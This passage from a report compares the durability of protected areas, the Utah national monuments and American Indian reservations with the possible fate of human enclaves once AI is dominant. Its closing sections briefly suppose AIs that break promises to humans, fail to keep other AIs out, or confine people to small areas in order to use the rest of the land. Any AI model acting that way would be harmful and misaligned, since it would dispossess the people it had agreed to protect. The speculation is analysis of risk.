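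Some cutbacks are also improvements. Governments created many parks by evicting the people who lived there, and a law that lets those people return counts as a loss of protection in the database. In 1990 Ecuador removed 2,088 square kilometres from Yasuní to give land rights to the Waorani, an Indigenous people, and added 2,460 elsewhere. But the land titles limited the Waorani's right to refuse oil drilling, so the change may have helped them less than its stated purpose suggests.

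Governments in Amazonia later reversed 67% of their cutbacks. Excluding those cases from the global total gives a reversal rate of about 18% for the rest of the world. A reversal doesn't necessarily restore what was there before.

Yosemite, in California, is the best-documented example because it was protected so early. Congress allowed roads in 1892 and removed about a third of the park in 1905 and 1906 for forestry and mining. In 1964 it protected more than half of that land again as wilderness. Today roads break up the forests that never regained protection much more than those inside the park. Forests that regained it, even decades later, are in better condition than those that never did. So late protection was well worthwhile, at least where little had been built in the meantime.

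Other protections hold for a long time and then fail. Supporters of drilling for oil in Alaska's Arctic National Wildlife Refuge made 114 unsuccessful proposals to Congress over 30 years. The oil was still there after each defeat, so they could try again, and in 2017 Congress approved drilling.

### Areas that nobody protects in practice

Counts of legal cutbacks leave out land that is protected only on paper, which may well cover a larger area. Kendall Jones and colleagues estimated in Science in 2018 that about a third of the world's protected land, or 6 million square kilometres, was under intense human pressure from sources such as roads, farms and towns. That is more than eleven times the area that governments had removed from protection by law.

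Some of this pressure is legal. Many countries allow farming in some protected areas, and some parks had villages in them from the start. The estimate is therefore better evidence that protected land is often far from wild than that governments have failed to enforce the law on a third of it.

Parks often lie on steep, remote or infertile ground, where few people would have cut down the trees even without protection. Comparing them with the rest of the country therefore overstates the effect of protection. Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff tried to correct for this in 2011 by matching protected land in 147 countries with unprotected land that had similar characteristics. Protection reduced the loss of natural land cover in 75% of the countries, but in about 80% of them, the matching cut the estimated benefit by half or more.

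Protection usually works, but less well than a map of surviving forests suggests. Many parks survive partly because their land has little value for other uses. This makes parks weaker evidence about enclaves after AI, since a steep, sunny, empty mountainside that is poor farmland might be an excellent place for solar panels.

In the tropics, governments are more likely to cut back large protected areas and those near population centres. In the Myanmar study's review of earlier work from several continents, economic motives come up most consistently, in nine studies. Companies and officials push harder to change the rules as the expected profit from mining or farming rises. Clear land rights and courts that people can use make it harder for them to succeed.

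Neglect can also lead to the loss of legal protection. In Brazil, protected areas that had already lost more forest were more likely to lose land or legal status later. Golden Kroner and colleagues describe this partly as governments bringing the law into line with how people already used the land. Oman cut its Arabian Oryx Sanctuary by 90% after poachers had killed much of the herd. Oil concessions covered the land it removed.

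The damage a cutback does is hard to measure. In three Myanmar reserves, land cover changed more between 2000 and 2020 on land the government had removed than on land it had kept. The cutbacks may have caused some of the difference, but officials often removed land because of villages and farms, so some of that land was probably changing already.

Protection can also lapse because the people responsible stop doing the work. In a 2025 paper in Nature Ecology and Evolution, Thomas Pienkowski, Matt Clark and colleagues called this "conservation abandonment". The term includes both formal cutbacks and projects that continue on paper after their managers have given up. The causes include short-term funding, changes of government, a poor fit with what local people need, and young people moving to the cities.

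Grimwood reports in *Imperial study highlights overlooked crisis of conservation abandonment*, a summary from the university that led the research, that Chile discontinued more than 20% of the fishing territories it had assigned to local communities. Experts on parts of southern and eastern Africa thought that about a third of the community groups there had joined a conservation scheme and later given up the work. For most other kinds of project, almost no information exists, because funders record the projects they start but rarely check whether those projects still exist.

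Ending a project can be reasonable, for example if a community takes over the work in a different form. Still, the African estimate is higher than the share of areas that governments have cut back in Amazonia or Australia, and ending these projects took no lobbying from mining companies. An enclave that depended on guards, inspectors or subsidies could fail in the same way if the money for them ran out.

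### Two monuments in Utah

The best-known recent case in the database, still ongoing, involves Bears Ears and Grand Staircase-Escalante, two national monuments in southern Utah. They cover large areas of canyons, plateaus and desert, with cliff dwellings, rock art and dinosaur fossils. Presidents have redrawn their boundaries three times in the past ten years.

Creating a national park takes an act of Congress, but a president can create a national monument by proclamation. The Antiquities Act of 1906 allows this to protect objects of historic or scientific interest on federal land, provided the reserved land is "the smallest area compatible with the proper care and management" of those objects. Monument status usually bans new mines, drilling and construction.

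Bill Clinton created Grand Staircase-Escalante in 1996, and Barack Obama created Bears Ears in December 2016, less than a month before leaving office. Donald Trump cut both in December 2017, Joe Biden restored them in October 2021, and Trump cut them again on 13 July 2026. The table gives each monument's size in acres, using figures from the White House and Richards (2026), *Trump carves deeper into Utah monument protections*.

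| | Bears Ears | Grand Staircase-Escalante |
|---|---|---|
| When created | 1.35 million | 1.7 million |
| Just before the 2017 cut | 1.35 million | 1.87 million |
| After the 2017 cut | 228,000 | about 1 million |
| After the 2021 restoration | 1.36 million | 1.87 million |
| After the 2026 cut | 121,000 | 182,000 |

Golden Kroner and colleagues estimate that the 2017 cuts removed 85% of one monument and 51% of the other. The 51% seems to be based on that monument's original size. Compared with its size just before the cut, the loss was about 46%. The 2026 cuts left each monument with less than 10% of the land it had the day before.

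Bears Ears had its full boundaries for about 60% of the nine and a half years between its creation and the second cut. The 2026 proclamations removed about 11,900 square kilometres from the two monuments. That is three-quarters as much as the federal government had removed from all its protected areas between 1892 and 2017, although much of it was land that Trump had already removed once. A database that counts events would record these removals as two events, regardless of their size.

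### Uranium, coal and the first mining claims

Grand Staircase-Escalante holds large coal reserves and the Bears Ears area has uranium, as ABC News' *What to know about Trump's order* (2026) explains. Clinton created Grand Staircase-Escalante partly to prevent coal mining on its Kaiparowits Plateau.

In giving his reasons for the cuts, Trump was unusually open about the minerals the country forgoes by protecting the land. The White House's *Modifying the Bears Ears National Monument* (2026) lists uranium, vanadium, copper, silver and other minerals, and calls them critical to national security. It adds that the country needs to reduce its reliance on foreign supplies more than it did in 2017, which is why the new boundaries leave out land that the first cut had kept. The companion proclamation, the White House's *Modifying the Grand Staircase-Escalante National Monument* (2026), makes the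 same argument with a longer list of minerals.

In the model from the first section, most of the shrinking and restoring seems to come from changes in V, the value that the protector places on the reserve, which shifted with each election. The minerals were there under Biden too, and he restored both monuments in full, citing their spiritual, cultural and prehistoric importance. Demand for minerals, which raises O, the opportunity cost, gave a president who already thought the monuments too large another reason to shrink them.

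A local company, Kimmerle Mining, filed seven claims inside the old boundaries of Bears Ears one day after the cut, according to KUER's *New mining claims crop up on land cut from Bears Ears* (2026). But the proclamation opened the land only after 60 days and gave no rights to anyone who staked a claim before then. Thompson (2026), in *NEWSWIRE*, counted 88 new claims between 11 September, when the land opened, and 24 November. Many were on old mining sites with piles of waste rock. The only operating uranium mill in the United States is nearby, outside Blanding.

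The claims cover little land so far. If each is the standard 20.66 acres, 88 claims cover about 1,800 acres, or 0.15% of the land Trump removed from Bears Ears. Many claims never become mines, but a valid claim can survive the monument's restoration, because a president who restores a monument normally has to respect existing rights. Biden's 2021 restoration came too late to prevent new claims and damage to the ground, according to a court filing by the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council and nine allied organisations (NRDC 2026).

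This gives supporters of mining a lasting advantage over the monument's defenders, because a canyon can't be restored once it has been mined. If each new president had an even chance of opening the land, full protection would survive five presidents in a row only 3% of the time. Supporters of mining could lose most of those elections and still get a mine.

The administration and the State of Utah (2026) answer that the land is still safe. It remains federal land, and laws passed since 1906 protect archaeological sites, fossils, graves and endangered species wherever they are. About 380,000 acres of the former Bears Ears monument and more than 800,000 acres in Grand Staircase-Escalante are Wilderness Study Areas, which the government must keep suitable for permanent protection by Congress. Utah's governor argues that smaller monuments let agencies concentrate on the places that matter most.

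This objection is fair, because the removed land keeps some protection. Several overlapping laws are harder to remove than one, and a president can't repeal an act of Congress. But much of the land outside the study areas has lost the general ban on new mines. A law that protects a burial site or a painted wall also does little for the surrounding landscape, which was a large part of why the tribes asked for the monument.

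### The tribes' part in running Bears Ears

Bears Ears was the first national monument that a president created at the urging of Native American tribes. Five tribes consider it ancestral land: the Hopi, Navajo, Zuni, Ute Mountain Ute and the Ute Indian Tribe of the Uintah and Ouray Reservation. Obama's proclamation set up a Bears Ears Commission, with an elected officer from each tribe, to advise federal agencies on managing the monument. The tribes later signed an agreement with the agencies to manage it together.

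In 2017 Trump shrank Bears Ears and weakened the tribes' role in managing it. According to the campaign group Grand Canyon Trust's *Trump Tries to Slash Bears Ears and Grand Staircase*, the tribes were to help manage only half of the smaller monument, and a local elected official joined their commission. In 2026 Trump abolished the commission. Federal agencies must still consult the tribes under other laws, and each of the five tribes gets a seat on a 15-member advisory committee. Four of the other members come from local governments, and Utah's governor recommends the remaining six.

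The tribes had influence at Bears Ears but no veto. One proclamation gave them their role, and a later one took it away without their consent. Bears Ears was never an enclave in this report's sense, because the tribes neither owned nor governed the land.

The database is also badly suited to recording what tribes lost. Under its definitions, letting tribes gather plants in national parks counts as 186 losses of protection, but abolishing a tribal commission doesn't count as one unless the rules on what people may do in the protected area also change.

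### Can a president undo a monument?

The Antiquities Act lets presidents "declare" monuments and "reserve" land for them. It doesn't mention shrinking or abolishing monuments, which is why there is a legal dispute over whether presidents can do either.

NRDC and its allies argue that the Constitution gives Congress power over federal land, so a president has only the power that Congress delegates. They say that in 1906 Congress delegated the power to protect monuments but not the power to remove that protection, and they add that a monument is by definition something that lasts. If presidents could remove protection, they argue, monuments would change with every election, and the objects inside them would be damaged before the next president could restore protection.

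The White House argues that the power to declare a monument includes the power to correct one. On this view, if a president finds that some objects don't deserve protection, or never did, the monument covers more than the smallest area needed, and the president can shrink it under the Act. In his proclamation, Trump called many of the features at Bears Ears "generic" and said that rock carvings and prehistoric campsites are common across the West. In 2025 the Justice Department published an opinion that presidents can alter their predecessors' monuments.

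Past practice supports the president's power to reduce monuments better than the wording of the Act does. Since 1912, presidents have issued more than a dozen proclamations doing so. Woodrow Wilson halved the Mount Olympus monument in Washington state, and Dwight Eisenhower reduced six monuments, including Arches and Glacier Bay. Several of these later became national parks, so an early cut doesn't always end an area's protection. But nobody has tested the practice in court, so its long history doesn't settle whether it was legal.

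The Supreme Court might be willing to limit the size of monuments. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in 2021 that the Antiquities Act deserved a fresh look, and he pointed to its requirement that monuments cover the smallest area needed to care for what they protect. But courts have given presidents wide discretion over size since 1920, when a challenge to the Grand Canyon monument failed. Even a ruling that monuments must be small wouldn't necessarily let presidents shrink existing ones without Congress.

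Lawsuits over Bears Ears have lasted almost as long as the monument itself. Tribes and environmental groups sued over Trump's 2017 cuts, but the court paused their cases after Biden restored the boundaries, so it never decided whether the cuts were legal. Utah and two of its counties then sued over Biden's restoration. A federal appeals court revived their lawsuit in June 2026 (Winslow, 2026, *Court revives lawsuit challenging decision to expand Utah national monuments*). Trump cut the monuments again three weeks later.

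On 13 October 2026, Judge Tanya Chutkan let the 2017 lawsuits go ahead. She also ordered the administration to give 48 hours' notice before any work that disturbs the ground on land removed from the monuments (Knox, 2026, *Judge reopens lawsuits challenging cuts of Bears Ears, Grand Staircase-Escalante*). The order doesn't forbid the work, but it gives opponents time to ask the court to stop it.

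Five tribes filed two more lawsuits on 18 November (Abourezk, 2026, *Tribes sue Trump administration over efforts to shrink Utah national monuments*). The Hopi, Zuni and Ute Mountain Ute are challenging the cut to Bears Ears and the end of the commission. The Ute Mountain Ute and two Paiute tribes are challenging the cut to Grand Staircase-Escalante. By late November, no court had decided whether a president may shrink a monument. In *Trump's Utah national monument cuts won't stop the legal tango* (Condos, 2026), a public lands expert says the boundaries will keep changing back and forth until a court or Congress decides.

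The decision will matter well beyond Utah, since presidents created most of the country's more than 100 national monuments, and the administration has reviewed at least four others for possible mining. If the tribes win, only Congress will be able to shrink a monument. That would make monuments considerably safer, judging by how long Congress refused to allow drilling in the Arctic refuge. The tribes would regain their role in managing Bears Ears, but the federal government would still own the land.

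## American Indian reservations: from treaty to allotment and after

Reservations are much closer than Bears Ears to the enclaves that people might want after AI, because a tribe on a reservation has land set aside for it and its own government. At Bears Ears, tribes advised on how to manage federal land. The United States promised many reservations to tribes permanently. Its record now covers more than two centuries, long enough to see how it broke those promises and what survived.

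### The other party to the treaty is also the trustee

A reservation typically began as the land a tribe kept when it signed a treaty giving up the rest, not as a gift from the government. Presidents created other reservations by executive order, and the government moved some tribes to places far from their own territory.

American courts came to rule that tribes had the right to live on and use this land, while the United States held the underlying title. A 1790 law barred anyone from buying land from a tribe except through a public treaty with the federal government. This kept out speculators but left tribes with only one possible buyer.

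Most tribal land today is trust land, which the United States holds for the benefit of a tribe or one of its members. The tribe or member generally can't sell, lease or give it away without federal approval, as the Congressional Research Service's *Tribal Lands* explains. This is close to inalienable title, except that the government can approve a sale. The government also has a legal duty to look after tribes' interests. That duty can include protecting their treaty rights, land and resources, according to the Service's *Selected Tribal Lands in 118th Congressional Districts*.

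The same government therefore negotiates with the tribe, manages its property and writes the laws that both must follow. A court can remove a private trustee who takes the trust's property for himself. But until 1946, tribes had no general right to sue the United States over a broken treaty, so they had to ask Congress for permission each time.

### Settlers' rights grew stronger as tribes' rights weakened

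The young United States had practical reasons to keep its promises to the tribes. It had little money and no standing army, and it feared that the tribes would side with a European power. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson wrote that the government would rather send soldiers against settlers who intruded on Indian land than fight the Indians, because this was "more just and less expensive".

Carlos, Feir and Redish (2022), in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy*, measure the strength of a property right by the probability that somebody will enforce it. By that measure, settlers' rights grew stronger during the nineteenth century and Indigenous nations' rights grew weaker, often because of the same laws.

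Squatting is the clearest example. A law of 1807 let the army remove people who settled illegally on federal or Indian land, but the army rarely did so. Squatters gained political influence as their numbers grew. In 1830 Congress gave squatters on public land the first right to buy 160 acres at the minimum price, and in 1841 it made this right permanent. The Homestead Act of 1862 let settlers get land free after living on and farming it for five years. Few people knew exactly where public land ended and tribal land began, so rewarding squatters also encouraged them to cross the boundary.

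Railways added to the pressure. In 1862 Congress promised land to the company building a line to the Pacific, although much of the route still crossed Indigenous territory. The same law committed the United States to ending Indian titles along the route as quickly as possible. In 1871 Congress stopped making treaties with tribes, and after that it could acquire their land by ordinary legislation.

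To test whether nearby settlers made tribes more likely to lose land, Carlos and colleagues divided the country into 1,855 modern counties and recorded when a tribe first gave up land in each, between 1790 and 1871. They modelled the chance of a transfer as

A(y) = A(y₀)·e^(xβ),

where A(y₀) is the baseline chance, x includes the density of settlers in the county and in its most densely settled neighbour, and β measures how much each factor matters. Even a low density of settlers next door raised the chance that the tribe would give up land, after allowing for settlers in the county itself. Some settlers may have moved towards land they expected the government to open soon, so the result doesn't prove that they caused every transfer. But it fits what officials said at the time.

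In California, more than 100 Indigenous nations signed 18 treaties in 1851. They gave up about 66.5 million acres in return for keeping about 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties and kept them hidden, and the nations lost the land without compensation. One of California's senators explained that some of the proposed reservations contained minerals. Once mining there became profitable, he said, "the whole Army of the United States could not expel the intruders".

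The Cherokee lost their land in Georgia although they farmed it productively and used the American courts to defend it. In 1832 the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. But gold had raised the value of the land, and in 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed a removal treaty that Carlos and colleagues consider invalid under both Cherokee and American law. The army then marched the Cherokee to what is now Oklahoma on the Trail of Tears.

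A few years later, the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville observed that Americans loved property more keenly than people anywhere else. This is a problem for the argument that AIs would respect human property for fear of losing their own. Settlers kept buying and investing in farms while the government took land from tribes, presumably because they didn't expect it would ever do the same to them.

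### The Black Hills

The Fort Laramie Treaty of 1868 followed a war in which the Sioux had fought to keep settlers off their land. In the treaty, the United States set apart the Great Sioux Reservation, including the Black Hills of what is now South Dakota, for their "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation" and agreed to keep unauthorised people out. No later treaty could give up any of the commonly held land unless at least three-quarters of the adult men signed it. This was a strong form of entrenchment because it required the consent of the people whom the treaty protected.

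According to the U.S. Supreme Court's 1980 opinion in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*, Lieutenant Colonel George Armstrong Custer led an expedition of close to 1,000 soldiers and civilians into the Black Hills in the summer of 1874 and confirmed that they contained gold. Newspapers across the country reported the discovery, and the opportunity cost of keeping the promise jumped within weeks.

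At first the army threatened intruders with force and occasionally used it. But General Philip Sheridan, who gave the orders, also said he would gladly support settlement if Congress ended the Sioux's rights. In 1875 a federal commission offered the Sioux $6 million for the Hills, or $400,000 a year in rent. Their leaders knew about the gold and wouldn't sell for less than $70 million.

After the talks failed, President Ulysses Grant decided that the army should stop resisting miners who entered the Black Hills. Sheridan passed on the order in November 1875 and told his subordinate to keep it confidential. The treaty was still law, but the army no longer enforced it against the miners.

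That winter, many Sioux were hunting outside the reservation, on land where the treaty allowed it. In December the government ordered them to return by 31 January or be treated as enemies, although the weather made the journey impossible. The army went to war with them. The Sioux defeated Custer at the Little Bighorn in June 1876, but the army took the weapons and horses of those who later surrendered, which left them dependent on government food.

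Congress then voted to stop feeding the Sioux until they gave up the Black Hills. The treaty had required rations for only four years, so Congress was free to end them. A new commission arrived with a finished agreement and showed it only to chiefs and other leading men. About 10% of the adult men signed. Congress made the agreement law anyway in February 1877, two and a half years after Custer found gold in the hills.

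The Sioux waited 103 years for a final judgment. Congress first let them sue in 1920, and they lost in 1942. They lost again in 1954 before the Indian Claims Commission, which Congress had created in 1946 to hear tribes' old grievances. The commission reopened the case because their former lawyers had presented it badly, and ruled in their favour in 1974. A higher court then held that the 1942 defeat barred them from claiming interest, though it called the government's conduct a "ripe and rank case of dishonorable dealings". Congress removed that bar in 1978.

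The remaining dispute was whether Congress had acted as a trustee or forced a sale. A trustee may exchange land for money if it makes an honest effort to get full value. The U.S. Supreme Court found no such effort, because Congress had never tried to compare the value of the rations with the value of the Hills. It upheld an award of $17.1 million, the estimated value of the land in 1877, plus interest at 5% a year.

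Simple interest at 5% for 103 years adds about $88 million, for a total of about $105 million. With annual compounding, the total would have been about $2.6 billion. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the Hills back, and it has stayed in a government account. Weaver, in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*, puts the unclaimed sum at more than $2 billion.

In the model from the first section, this compensation is part of P, the penalty for breaking a protection. But a penalty deters only if the protector expects to pay it and cares about it at the time. If Congress had known in 1877 that it would owe $105 million in 1980, and had discounted the future at 5% a year, the payment would have seemed equivalent to about $690,000, only 4% of the value of the land. In fact Congress had no reason to expect any penalty, because the Sioux couldn't sue without its permission.

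### How allotment broke up the reservations

The Dawes Act of 1887 did more damage than any single land seizure, though many of its supporters believed Indians would prosper if they gave up communal life and became private farmers. Western settlers also supported the policy because they wanted more land.

Under the original terms of allotment, the government gave 160 acres of a reservation to each head of a household and 40 to each child. It declared the rest "surplus" and sold it to settlers. On a hypothetical reservation of a million acres, with 1,000 families of three children each, the families would get 280,000 acres and the tribe would lose the other 720,000, or 72% of its land, before any family had sold a plot.

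The families' plots were supposed to stay in trust for 25 years, after which the owners could sell them. In 1906 Congress let officials end the trust early for anyone they judged "competent". Project 1492's *Allotment Assimilation* notes that ending the trust also made the land taxable. An owner with a farm but little cash could then lose the farm over unpaid taxes, like the family in the earlier example whose garden became valuable to a data centre.

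Tribal land fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, according to the Federal Emergency Management Agency's page *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*. That is a loss of 65% in 47 years, or about 2.2% a year. The encyclopedia article *Dawes General Allotment Act* gives 52 million acres for 1934, and Who Built America?'s *A Bill of Rights for the Indians* reproduces a contemporary account that puts the 1887 total at 113 million. Even if the lowest starting figure and the highest final figure are both right, tribes lost more than half their land.

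The remaining plots also became difficult to use. When an owner died, the heirs usually inherited shares in the whole plot, and their own heirs divided those shares again. The National Laboratory of the Rockies notes that some plots now have hundreds of owners. Land that outsiders own inside a reservation can also limit a tribe's power to tax, plan and enforce its laws.

To reverse this, the U.S. Department of the Interior paid $1.69 billion over ten years to buy shares in land from more than 123,000 people, mostly so that tribes could manage the land as a whole again. The shares added up to about 3 million acres. Almost all of this land had never left Indian ownership, so the programme recovered very little of what tribes had lost to outsiders.

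### Lone Wolf and the missing signatures

The Medicine Lodge Treaty of 1867 gave the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache the same safeguard as the Sioux. They couldn't give up any of their common land, in what is now Oklahoma, unless three-quarters of the adult men signed.

In 1892 federal commissioners collected 456 signatures for an agreement to allot the reservation and sell the surplus for $2 million, or less than $1 an acre. The government's local agent certified that the tribes had 562 adult men, so 456 was enough. But the agreement also gave land to several named "friends of the Indians", including the agent. When the Senate later asked for the real number, the Interior Department found a list with 639 men aged 21 or over, which meant the agreement was 23 signatures short.

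The tribes said that interpreters had also lied to them about the terms. They explained that their land suited cattle but was too dry for reliable crops, so the plots would be too small to live on. At a council in 1899, 571 men protested. Congress removed the gift to the agent and added 480,000 acres of shared pasture, but it didn't ask the tribes to approve the changes. It passed the agreement in 1900 as an addition to a bill about a reservation in Idaho.

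A Kiowa leader named Lone Wolf sued, but the government opened the land to settlers in August 1901, while his appeal was pending. He lost in the U.S. Supreme Court. *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) held that Congress could override a treaty with a tribe by passing a law. The judges refused to consider the missing signatures or the alleged fraud, which they said were matters for Congress alone. They presumed that Congress had acted in good faith and called the sale "a mere change in the form of investment".

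The Court reasoned that Congress might need to act in an emergency, and that a rule requiring the tribe's consent would prevent it from protecting the tribe. This turned the trustee's duty into a reason to ignore the treaty. It also meant that the consent rule could not stop Congress from overriding the treaty. About 71% of the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache men had signed, compared with 10% of the Sioux men, but both groups lost their land.

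Kiowa landholdings fell by more than 90% between 1887 and 1934, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (2025). In 1955 the Indian Claims Commission awarded the three tribes $2 million for land the government had taken illegally.

The 1980 Sioux decision weakened *Lone Wolf* but didn't overturn it. Courts now examine whether Congress really tried to pay full value, and if it didn't, the tribe can claim compensation. But Congress can still override a treaty and take the land. Having to pay the market price may not deter a protector that expects to earn far more from the land, and it doesn't help people who would refuse to sell at any price.

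### How much land was lost, and what was left

Allotment was only the last stage of a much larger loss of land. In *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples*, Farrell, Burow and colleagues (2021) tried to measure the total loss in the lower 48 states. They used treaties, court records, tribes' own archives and other sources to find where each tribe had lived, often before its last forced move, and compared those places with the land that governments recognise as tribal today.

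Tribes were once present on about 7 million square kilometres. Today they have recognised land on about 427,000, a loss of 93.9%. If an area that several tribes used is counted once for each of them, the loss is 98.9%. About 42% of the tribes have no recognised land. The rest hold an average of 2.6% of their former area, though the median is only 0.4%.

Their present land also differs from what they had before:

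| Feature | Present land compared with historical land |
|---|---|
| Days above 100°F | About 1.8 more a year |
| Rain and snow | 23% less |
| Chance of lying over an oil or gas basin | 19% lower |
| Drought | Slightly milder on average, but worse for 36% of tribes |
| Wildfire hazard | No clear average difference, but higher for 48% of tribes |
| Terrain | 29% less rugged and 21% lower, which usually suits farming |

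The common belief that tribes got the worst land is partly right. Their land is hotter and drier, but some of it is flatter. The oil result is fairly weak, because there is no clear difference in the share of land with producing wells when the comparison includes Oklahoma's tribal areas.

The loss figures are approximate. Farrell and colleagues had precise maps of present tribal land but could place historical land only by county, and they counted a whole county if a tribe had used any of it, which probably inflates the historical area. Missing records for some tribes and places have the opposite effect. The present total is also inflated, because it includes large statistical areas in Oklahoma where other people own much of the land.

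Most of the study's 93.9% was land that the United States had never guaranteed to a tribe as a reservation, or that the tribe had given up by treaty, often under pressure. The 65% fall between 1887 and 1934 is therefore more relevant to how safe an enclave is once somebody has promised to protect it.

### Recovery after 1934

Congress ended allotment in the Indian Reorganization Act of 1934. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tribal Land and Ownership Statuses*, the law gave tribes more control over their own administration and let the Interior Department take land into trust for them again.

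Less than twenty years after this change, Congress tried to end the relationship altogether. Under a policy known as termination, it withdrew recognition from a number of tribes in the 1950s and 1960s, hoping their members would merge into the general population. These tribes also lost federal protection for their land. From the 1970s, Congress moved back towards tribal self-government and restored recognition to some of them, starting with the Menominee of Wisconsin in 1973.

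The United States had 574 federally recognised tribes in the early 2020s, many with their own legislatures, police and courts. It holds about 56 million acres in trust for tribes and their members, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Native American ownership governance*. If that figure covers the same kinds of land as the 1934 figure of 48 million, the total has grown by about 17% since allotment ended.

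In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Supreme Court also ruled, by five votes to four, that the Muscogee (Creek) reservation still existed, though Oklahoma had treated it as abolished for about a century. Jimcy McGirt, a member of the Seminole Nation, had argued that the state had no power to convict him because his crimes took place on the reservation. The Court found that Congress had allotted the land and weakened the tribe's government but had never clearly abolished the reservation it had promised. Lower courts soon applied the same reasoning to other tribes, and most of eastern Oklahoma was again treated as Indian country in criminal law.

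The main effect of *McGirt* was that the federal government and the tribes, not the state, would prosecute serious crimes by Indians on the Creek reservation. The decision didn't give any land back, and non-Indians kept their houses in Tulsa, much of which lies inside the reservation. Two years later the Court narrowed the decision's effect in *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta*, again by five votes to four, by allowing states to prosecute non-Indians who commit crimes against Indians on reservations. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who was in the *McGirt* majority, had died between the two decisions. Congress could still abolish the reservation by passing a law that clearly said so.

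### Why anything was left

Some Indigenous groups avoided removal partly because few outsiders wanted their land. Carlos and colleagues suggest this is why most Indigenous people in Michigan were able to stay in the 1830s, when the government was expelling the Cherokee from Georgia. Michigan was colder than Georgia, and its land was in less demand. Indigenous people there also protected themselves by saving the payments they received for earlier land cessions and using them to buy land at public sales.

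Low value can't explain everything, though, because the differences in the table are too small and the value of land can change. The Osage became rich when they found oil under a reservation that settlers had not thought worth having.

The end of allotment probably mattered more. If tribal land had continued to shrink by 2.2% a year after 1934, only about 6 million acres would remain today, instead of 56 million. The decline might have slowed anyway as the best land ran out, but the difference is still large. The United States was about as powerful and as eager for land after 1934 as before, but it had stopped creating plots that poor families could sell and officials could tax.

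Tribes had little power to force that change. Many Native Americans had become citizens only in 1924, and some states kept them from voting for decades afterwards. The reform came largely from John Collier, the federal commissioner of Indian affairs, whose office helped draft the bill. In the model's terms, V rose because a sympathetic official took charge of the policy. V fell again under termination, when Congress took a different view of what was good for Indians.

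Tribes later became better able to defend themselves as they won the right to sue, hired lawyers, lobbied Congress and found allies among other Americans. Those efforts depended on tribes surviving as organised groups. By 1917, before Congress had let them sue, the Sioux were holding yearly meetings to study the treaty and prepare a claim. If they had accepted the loss of the Black Hills, nobody else would have had a reason to bring the claim.

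### How far the comparison with AI holds

Humans who negotiate an enclave before AIs become dominant would be in a similar position to the tribes that dealt with the early United States. They would have real bargaining power when they signed, but much less by the time they needed the other side to comply. The settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, or about 13-fold in 90 years. An AI economy growing at 30% a year would grow that much in about ten years.

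The Black Hills also show that a reserve can be lost even if its protector doesn't want the land. Miners went in first, and the government decided that stopping them was too much trouble. An AI system willing to leave a human enclave alone might still fail to keep other AIs out, or decide that the guards would be more useful elsewhere.

But the United States often created reservations to confine people and free the rest of the land for settlers, so many protected their residents poorly from the start. Humans who designed an enclave while they still held power could choose better land and avoid depending on the protector for food. The comparison is closer if AIs design the enclave, because an AI that moved people into a small area so that it could use everywhere else would have much the same motive as the officials who created many reservations.

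People should be especially cautious about expecting a recovery like the one Native Americans have had since 1934. Native Americans eventually gained votes and access to courts in the society that had taken their land, and some of its citizens came to sympathise with them. People in an enclave might have no vote among AIs and no court that could make an AI return what it took. The Sioux could also spend a century pursuing their claim because they still had other land to live on. People who lost the farmland or clean air of their only enclave might not survive long enough to bring a case.

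## Isolated peoples in the Amazon and on India's islands

Peoples who avoid lasting contact with outsiders can't sue the state that protects them, bargain with it or vote against it, whereas the Sioux could hire lawyers and keep their claim alive for a century. Critics think governments neglect these peoples partly because they don't vote and because loggers, miners and oil companies want their land, according to PBS's *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade*. These peoples can add very little to the penalty for breaking a protection (P), so whether it holds depends almost entirely on how much the state values leaving them alone (V).

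In the Andaman and Nicobar Islands, the Indian government protects isolated peoples under the same main law, but the value of their land varies. It keeps outsiders away from North Sentinel Island, which has little they want. On Great Nicobar, which lies near a major shipping route, it is releasing tribal land for a port and a town.

### North Sentinel Island

North Sentinel has about 60 square kilometres of dense forest surrounded by coral reefs. Nobody knows how many people live there. Cyprus Mail's *What's eaten where North Sentinel Island* (2021) gives a range of 15 to 500, while Vajiram IAS, an Indian exam-coaching company, cites an estimate of 50 from the 2011 census.

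In 1880 a British expedition kidnapped several Sentinelese islanders and took them to Port Blair, where captives fell ill and died. Indian anthropologists began visiting with gifts in the 1960s, and in 1991 some islanders came close enough to take coconuts from the visitors' hands. Officials then worried that photographs of a friendly tribe would tempt other people to visit, according to *The Sentinelese Indigenous Tribes* (2020), and the government moved to a policy of no contact. Under this policy, which the government calls "eyes on, hands off", officials watch from the sea and air but don't land. M. Sasikumar, a government anthropologist who helped draft a policy document on the islanders, strongly supported the approach in an interview with The Hindu.

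A 1956 regulation bans outsiders from North Sentinel Island and the surrounding sea. Outlook Business' *American Arrested for Trespassing on North Sentinel Island* puts the limit at five nautical miles, or about 9 km, though Vajiram IAS describes a reserve extending 5 km from the shore. Patrol boats enforce the ban. The Ministry of Tribal Affairs told parliament that a 2012 amendment added tougher punishments, including prison.

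Some people still reach North Sentinel despite the ban. In 2006 two fishermen went missing, and a helicopter search found their bodies half buried in the sand. In November 2018 the islanders killed John Allen Chau, a young American missionary who had paid fishermen to take him there. The Citizen's *Government Policy is Complicit in the Death of John Allen Chau* points out that three months before his death, the home ministry had stopped requiring a special permit for 29 islands, including North Sentinel. The ban on entering tribal reserves still applied.

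In March 2025 another American, Mykhailo Polyakov, landed, left a coconut and a can of cola on the beach, and went away without meeting anyone. Police arrested him. A year earlier he had allegedly filmed members of the Jarawa, another protected people in the Andamans, according to CounterVortex's *Isolated people under threat in Andaman Islands*.

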